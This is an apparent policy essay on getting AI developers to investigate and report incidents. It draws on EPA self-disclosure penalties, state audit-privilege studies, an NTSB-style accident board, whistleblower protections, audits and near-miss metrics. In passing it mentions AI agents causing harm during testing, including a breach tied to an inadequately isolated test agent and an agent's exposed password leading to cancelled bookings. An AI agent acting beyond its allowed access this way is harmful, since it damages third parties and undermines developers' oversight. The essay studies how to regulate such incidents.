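The best evidence on how companies respond to protection from penalties comes from pollution regulation. Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has reduced fines for violations that companies find and disclose themselves. Its fines have two parts, one for what the company gained by breaking the rule and one for the gravity of the violation. Under the policy's 2000 revision, a company that meets nine conditions doesn't pay the gravity part, and the EPA generally won't recommend criminal prosecution.

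Among other things, the company must find the violation through a systematic programme, disclose it within 21 days, correct it within 60 days and take steps to prevent a repeat. The policy excludes repeated violations and those that cause serious harm. A company that meets every condition except the systematic programme gets 75% off the gravity part of the penalty.

Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared about 3,400 violations disclosed under the policy with those the EPA found on its own between 1994 and 1999. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the disclosed violations but 17% of those in the agency's ordinary cases. Before any discount, the average fine was $5,674 for a disclosed violation and $17,800 in the EPA's own administrative cases. The telephone company GTE disclosed 600 violations at its 314 sites, and 511 of these were failures to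 notify authorities about batteries containing acid.

The structure of the discount may explain part of this. A company that discloses still pays for what it gained, while one that stays silent risks the whole fine. So disclosing saves money on average only if the chance of getting caught exceeds the gain's share of the fine. GTE had gained $52,264, and the gravity part of its fine was $2.38 million, so disclosing made sense if the chance of discovery was above about 2%. If the gain is half the fine, as it might be for a company that never bought an expensive filter, the chance has to be above 50%.

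The same discount would give an AI developer good reason to disclose that it had filed a form late, but little reason to disclose that it had saved two months by testing agents without proper isolation.

Pfaff and Sanchirico offer other possible explanations. Paperwork may be cheaper to check than emissions. Victims can often sue over emissions that a company has disclosed, but usually not over a missing form that it has since filed. Some companies may even disclose trivial violations to distract the EPA from serious ones. The data can't show which explanation is right, or how many companies found serious violations, corrected them and told nobody.

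That last possibility matters because a company that investigates and fixes a problem without disclosing it has done most of what a regulator wants. In AI, this secrecy would be worse when rivals have the same fault, because they would learn nothing from the investigation.

### Whether protection hides wrongdoing

The main objection to these protections is that they help companies hide wrongdoing and deprive victims of evidence. The EPA's record gives some reason for concern. Nearly 28,000 facilities made disclosures between 1995 and 2020, according to EHS Daily Advisor, and the agency refused relief because of serious harm or imminent danger fewer than a dozen times. Most disclosures were probably minor, but the agency may also not have examined them closely. National Law Review reports that the EPA's inspector general recommended national guidance for screening electronic disclosures, to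 help staff notice possible crimes and imminent hazards.

American states have tried narrower and broader protections. Guerrero and Innes (2008), in *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing*, compared how these protections affected toxic emissions and government inspections from 1989 to 2003.

| State law | Estimated effect on emissions | Estimated effect on inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege for companies' audit documents | 8–16% lower | 5–15% lower |
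| Limited relief similar to the EPA's | Lower, but not always statistically significant | 5–10% lower |
| Complete immunity for self-reported violations | 5–12% higher | 7–17% higher |

Guerrero and Innes explain the difference by saying that every kind of protection encourages companies to look for problems, but complete immunity also removes much of the reason to avoid causing them. The result for privilege also appears in the published version of the study, *Self-Policing Statutes* (2013).

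Of the 22 states with immunity, 20 also had privilege, so the two effects were difficult to separate. Adding the estimates together suggests that emissions were about 4% lower in a state with both. The study's emissions figures come from companies' own reports. If immunity made companies measure more carefully, recorded pollution could have risen without any increase in actual pollution.

Still, this is real evidence that the breadth of a protection matters, and it supports a narrow version for AI. Such a protection could follow these rules:

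- It covers the investigators' opinions, but not logs, transcripts or measured results.
- It reduces the regulator's fine, but not compensation for victims.
- It applies only if the company completes the investigation and makes the correction by an agreed date.
- It excludes deliberate or reckless conduct and any case in which the company destroyed evidence.

GovAI recommends a pilot, which makes sense because nobody has tested such an arrangement on AI developers. Near-misses would be a good place to start, since they have no victims who need the evidence. A harder case arises if the same fault later hurts somebody and the old analysis shows that the company knew about it. Under the third rule above, a company that had found the fault and not fixed it would lose its protection.

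### A penalty for failing to look

Protection makes investigation less costly for a developer but doesn't give it a reason to investigate. In the earlier hypothetical example, a developer shielded from every consequence of knowing still expected to lose $100,000 by investigating.

Pfaff and Sanchirico show why ordinary fines can discourage companies from investigating. Suppose a violation causes $1 million of harm. The regulator discovers it 30% of the time if the company has investigated, because there are documents to find, and 15% of the time if it hasn't. A fine of $3.33 million gives a company that has investigated the right incentive to fix the problem, because its expected fine equals the harm. But a company that hasn't investigated expects to pay only $500,000, half as much.

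The proposed remedy is a higher fine for companies that didn't investigate. A fine of $6.67 million would bring such a company's expected fine to $1 million, the same as for a company that did investigate. Halving the fine for companies that investigated would also remove the advantage of ignorance, but it would give those companies too little reason to fix what they found.

A regulator often can't observe how hard a company looked, so Pfaff and Sanchirico propose three substitutes.

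**How the regulator found the violation.** In their example, 70% of the detected companies that had investigated are caught with a revealing document, compared with 20% of those that hadn't. Charging 1⅓ times the harm when there is a document and eight times the harm when there isn't makes the expected fine equal to the harm for both. (The published text gives the lower fine as one-third of the harm, but the sums work only with one and one-third.)

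A company that tells the regulator what it found pays a smaller penalty than it would expect to pay if it stayed silent. The reduction works only if the disclosure is truthful, and a company might admit to small harms while hiding large ones.

The regulator adds a fine if the problem was so cheap to fix that any company that knew about it would have fixed it.

Under the rule about documents, a damning memo oddly reduces the fine, which might make engineers less afraid to write one. But the rule depends on probabilities that nobody knows for AI, and a company could write memos for show. The rule about cheap corrections is more practical. If the booking agent's password later led to cancelled reservations, the regulator would only have to show that withdrawing the password would have cost little compared with the expected harm.

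A penalty that applies only after harm must be very large to encourage investigation. In the invented case, only 1% of uninvestigated alerts lead to harm (a 20% chance of a fault times a 5% chance of harm). If the regulator can prove a failure to investigate in half of those cases, the fine must exceed $20 million to outweigh the developer's $100,000 loss from investigating. If the regulator also re-examines one in five closed alerts at random and proves half of the failures, a fine of about $1 million is enough. That is the most California can fine a large developer for failing to report.

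Without legal protection, the developer loses $500,000 by investigating, and each of these fines has to be five times as large. Protection and penalties therefore work better together, because a modest fine can change the decision only when the developer doesn't lose too much money by being candid.

### Proving that a company failed to look

A regulator could rarely prove what an investigation would have found, so the rule shouldn't require it. The regulator should only have to show from the company's records that an alert met a written trigger, that an obvious next step was possible with modest effort, and that nobody took that step or recorded a good reason for not taking it.

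In the booking case, the alert and the ticket would show that the engineer closed the matter without spending an hour checking the other agents' passwords. That is a strong case even though nobody was harmed.

Missing records should count against the company, since deleting tickets would otherwise be its best defence. The company should still win if it shows that it considered the next step and had a sensible reason to stop. To limit outcome bias, the regulator could give the ticket to engineers from other companies, without telling them how the event ended, and ask what they would have checked.

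A team that investigates in good faith but misses the cause shouldn't be penalized, because that would make investigators reluctant to record any conclusion that might turn out to be wrong. However, companies might do superficial investigations just to satisfy the rule. IAPS suggests legal sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting, with approved independent auditors to help detect it.

### Mandatory, voluntary and mixed reporting

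*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, distinguishes mandatory reports by companies, voluntary reports by individuals and groups, and citizen reports by the public, journalists and watchdogs. It recommends using all three because each is inadequate on its own. In health care, voluntary systems missed incidents and produced data that couldn't be compared.

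Mandatory reporting doesn't guarantee compliance. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes low compliance with mandatory reporting of vaccine reactions, and suggests that reporting works better when the people reporting have their own interest in reducing the risk, or when the law combines the duty with a safe harbour. But the vaccine example may not be a good guide to how a well-enforced mandate would work. Gailmard and colleagues classify the main American system for vaccine reactions as voluntary, with duties for some providers, so many people who see a reaction may not know whether they have to report it.

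Gailmard and colleagues favour a system that starts by requiring reports of a narrow set of severe events and keeps other reports voluntary. This would keep the burden low, but companies could choose whether to report near-misses. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would make reporting a legal duty, drawing on nuclear power, aviation and the life sciences. But it covers systems after deployment, so it could miss a failure during testing, like the one that led to the Hugging Face breach.

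The California Report also suggests that developers could earn an exemption from some mandatory reports by testing a product thoroughly before release and publishing a summary. This exemption would be a bad idea for AI agents, because several of the most serious incidents of 2026 happened during tests.

The strongest reason for a mixed system is that each channel provides a check on the others. If hotels keep complaining about cancelled bookings that the agent's developer has never reported, the regulator knows to examine that developer's closed tickets.

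Protection should cover mandatory reports as well as voluntary ones. The EPA reduces penalties only for violations that companies discover and disclose voluntarily, while the EU's aviation rule also protects people who were obliged to report. The EU's approach would suit AI better because, under the EPA's, reports of an event would lose protection once lawmakers made them mandatory.

### An accident board for AI

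For the most serious events, the company shouldn't be the only investigator. CSET recommends an independent agency to look for root causes and make safety recommendations. Such an agency could carry out the independent investigations that GovAI wants.

The usual model is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which is separate from the transport regulators and can't impose fines. It determines the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes. People who sue for damages can't use the board's report as evidence, but they can use the factual material that its investigators collect. Engineers from the airline and the manufacturer take part because they know the aircraft, but the companies' lawyers and insurers aren't allowed to.

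An AI board would need stronger powers to obtain evidence than crash investigators do. Crash investigators can go to the site and collect the wreckage, but the logs and the model from an AI incident are usually on the developer's own computers. The METR and Redwood researchers who studied the Hugging Face breach couldn't question the main model. A board would need legal authority to secure the records and run the model, and staff with the skills to do both. Such people are scarce, and developers can pay them far more than a government agency can.

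The board should also investigate some near-misses, as the NTSB has done with aircraft that almost collided on runways. If it waited for deaths, it would overlook the same kinds of events that a high reporting threshold excludes. The board could investigate only a few cases, so developers should still have to conduct their own first inquiry. Otherwise, they might leave all investigation to the board.

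### Whistleblowers and audits

A board can't choose to investigate a case it hasn't heard about, and staff who think a ticket was closed too early are among the few people who could report one. But whistleblower laws may not cover these staff. The California Report notes that many existing protections concern violations of the law, and that a company can create a risk by breaking its own policies without breaking any law. It also raises the question of whether to protect contractors, who may run some of a developer's tests.

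SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public that results from a catastrophic risk. A large developer must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and send anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. The updates are a good idea because they make it harder for the developer to drop a matter quietly.

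An engineer who worries about test agents' passwords would probably not qualify for protection, because the job is too ordinary and the danger too small. If the same law also required investigation, ignoring a listed alert would become a violation that staff could report, but the law would also have to protect a wider group of employees.

Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor who only confirms that a company has an incident procedure will learn little about whether staff follow it. Auditors of American railroads in 1989 learned much more by reviewing accidents that the companies hadn't reported. An AI auditor could review closed tickets in the same way, as long as the auditor, not the company, selects them. The auditor could also stage a few alerts and see how staff respond.

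If developers choose and pay their auditors, an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. The regulator could reduce this problem by repeating some of the checks itself.

### Measuring whether companies investigate

More reports don't necessarily mean more investigation, so a regulator needs other measures. Each of those below can mislead if used alone.

| Measure | Good sign | How it can mislead |
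|---|---|---|
| Share of incidents that outsiders found first | It falls | It is also low if outsiders can't see what the system does |
| Delay between an event and its detection | It falls | It rises when a company searches old records and finds something |
| Near-misses per unit of use | Unclear without other evidence | Better detection raises it |
| Incidents with a cause the company has seen before | They become rarer | Teams can give the same cause a new name |
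| Corrections completed on time | The share rises | Companies may choose easy corrections |
| Closed alerts that a reviewer would reopen | The share falls | A small sample gives an uncertain answer |

Randomly re-examining closed alerts is the most direct test for under-investigation, since it includes events nobody thought worth reporting. Suppose a company closes 2,000 alerts in a year without investigating them. Reviewers re-examine 100 and conclude that the company should have investigated five. The best estimate for the year is 100 alerts that needed investigation, but the sample is so small that the true number could be from about 30 to 230. Reviewers can get a more useful answer by sampling more heavily from dangerous tests and from tickets that staff closed within minutes.

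Outsiders' discoveries can help estimate how many incidents a company misses. Suppose outsiders find ten incidents, and the company already knew about eight of them. This suggests the company detects about 80% of its incidents, so if it has found 40, the total is probably around 50. But outsiders mostly notice incidents with visible effects, which the company is also more likely to notice, so 80% is probably too high.

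When regulators measure how long companies take to detect incidents, they should separate the incidents found by routine monitoring from those found in look-back reviews. If a regulator ranked companies by average delay, Anthropic's search of its old records, which uncovered the visa applications, would have made it look worse than a company that never searched.

GovAI wants developers to plan how they will fix failures, and someone to check whether the fixes are made. A regulator could count a correction as complete only after the company has repeated the test that showed the fault. The completion rate would then partly reflect safety as well as paperwork.

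### The missing denominator

A count of near-misses, like a count of harms, is hard to interpret without a denominator. Santoro shows how difficult it is to choose one, even in health care, where hospitals already track adverse events. The denominator could be the number of outputs an AI system produces, clinical decisions in which a doctor responds to its advice, or patient visits during which it is running. A single hospital stay can involve hundreds of outputs that no doctor sees, and counting visits gives a trivial use of AI the same weight as a decisive one. Clinical decisions seem the most useful unit, but most electronic health records don't identify which decisions involved AI.

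AI agents have the same difficulty. Suppose a booking agent has ten near-misses in 10,000 tasks, and each task takes 200 actions. That is one near-miss per 1,000 tasks, or one per 200,000 actions. If a new version takes twice as many actions to do the same work and still has ten near-misses, the rate per action halves even though the agent is no safer. Tasks are therefore the better unit here. For test agents, it would be even better to count only the runs in which the agent could reach a live system, because the other runs carry no risk of this kind of event.

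An overall rate can also hide problems in a small but dangerous share of uses. Santoro wants health-care figures broken down by race, gender, insurance status and type of treatment. An AI developer could similarly report hacking tests separately from ordinary coding, so that millions of safe coding sessions don't hide a problem in a few thousand hacking tests.

Vaccine safety monitoring offers a partial solution. Anyone can report a suspected reaction to the main American reporting system, which helps detect new reactions but can't show how common they are. A second system, the Vaccine Safety Datalink, uses the records of health-care organisations, so researchers know how many people received each vaccine. An AI regulator could similarly collect incident reports from everyone and obtain detailed usage figures from a few large developers.

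Even with a good denominator, the rate of reported near-misses depends on how many the company finds. In this invented example, the agent becomes safer while reports triple:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Test runs | 1 million | 2 million |
| Actual near-misses per million runs | 100 | 50 |
| Share that the company finds and reports | 20% | 60% |
| Reports | 20 | 60 |
| Reports per million runs | 20 | 30 |

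The agent has become twice as safe, and the company now finds three times as large a share of its near-misses. Yet a newspaper would report that near-misses had tripled, and even a careful analyst who used the right denominator would see a 50% increase.

In practice, nobody can see the second row of the table, but staged alerts and re-examined tickets give an estimate of the third. Harmful incidents are harder to miss, so they provide a useful comparison. If reports of near-misses rise while harmful incidents per run stay level or fall, the company is probably getting better at finding near-misses. If both rise, the system has probably become more dangerous. A regulator should expect reports to increase during the first few years of a new rule, and be more suspicious of a large developer that sends none.
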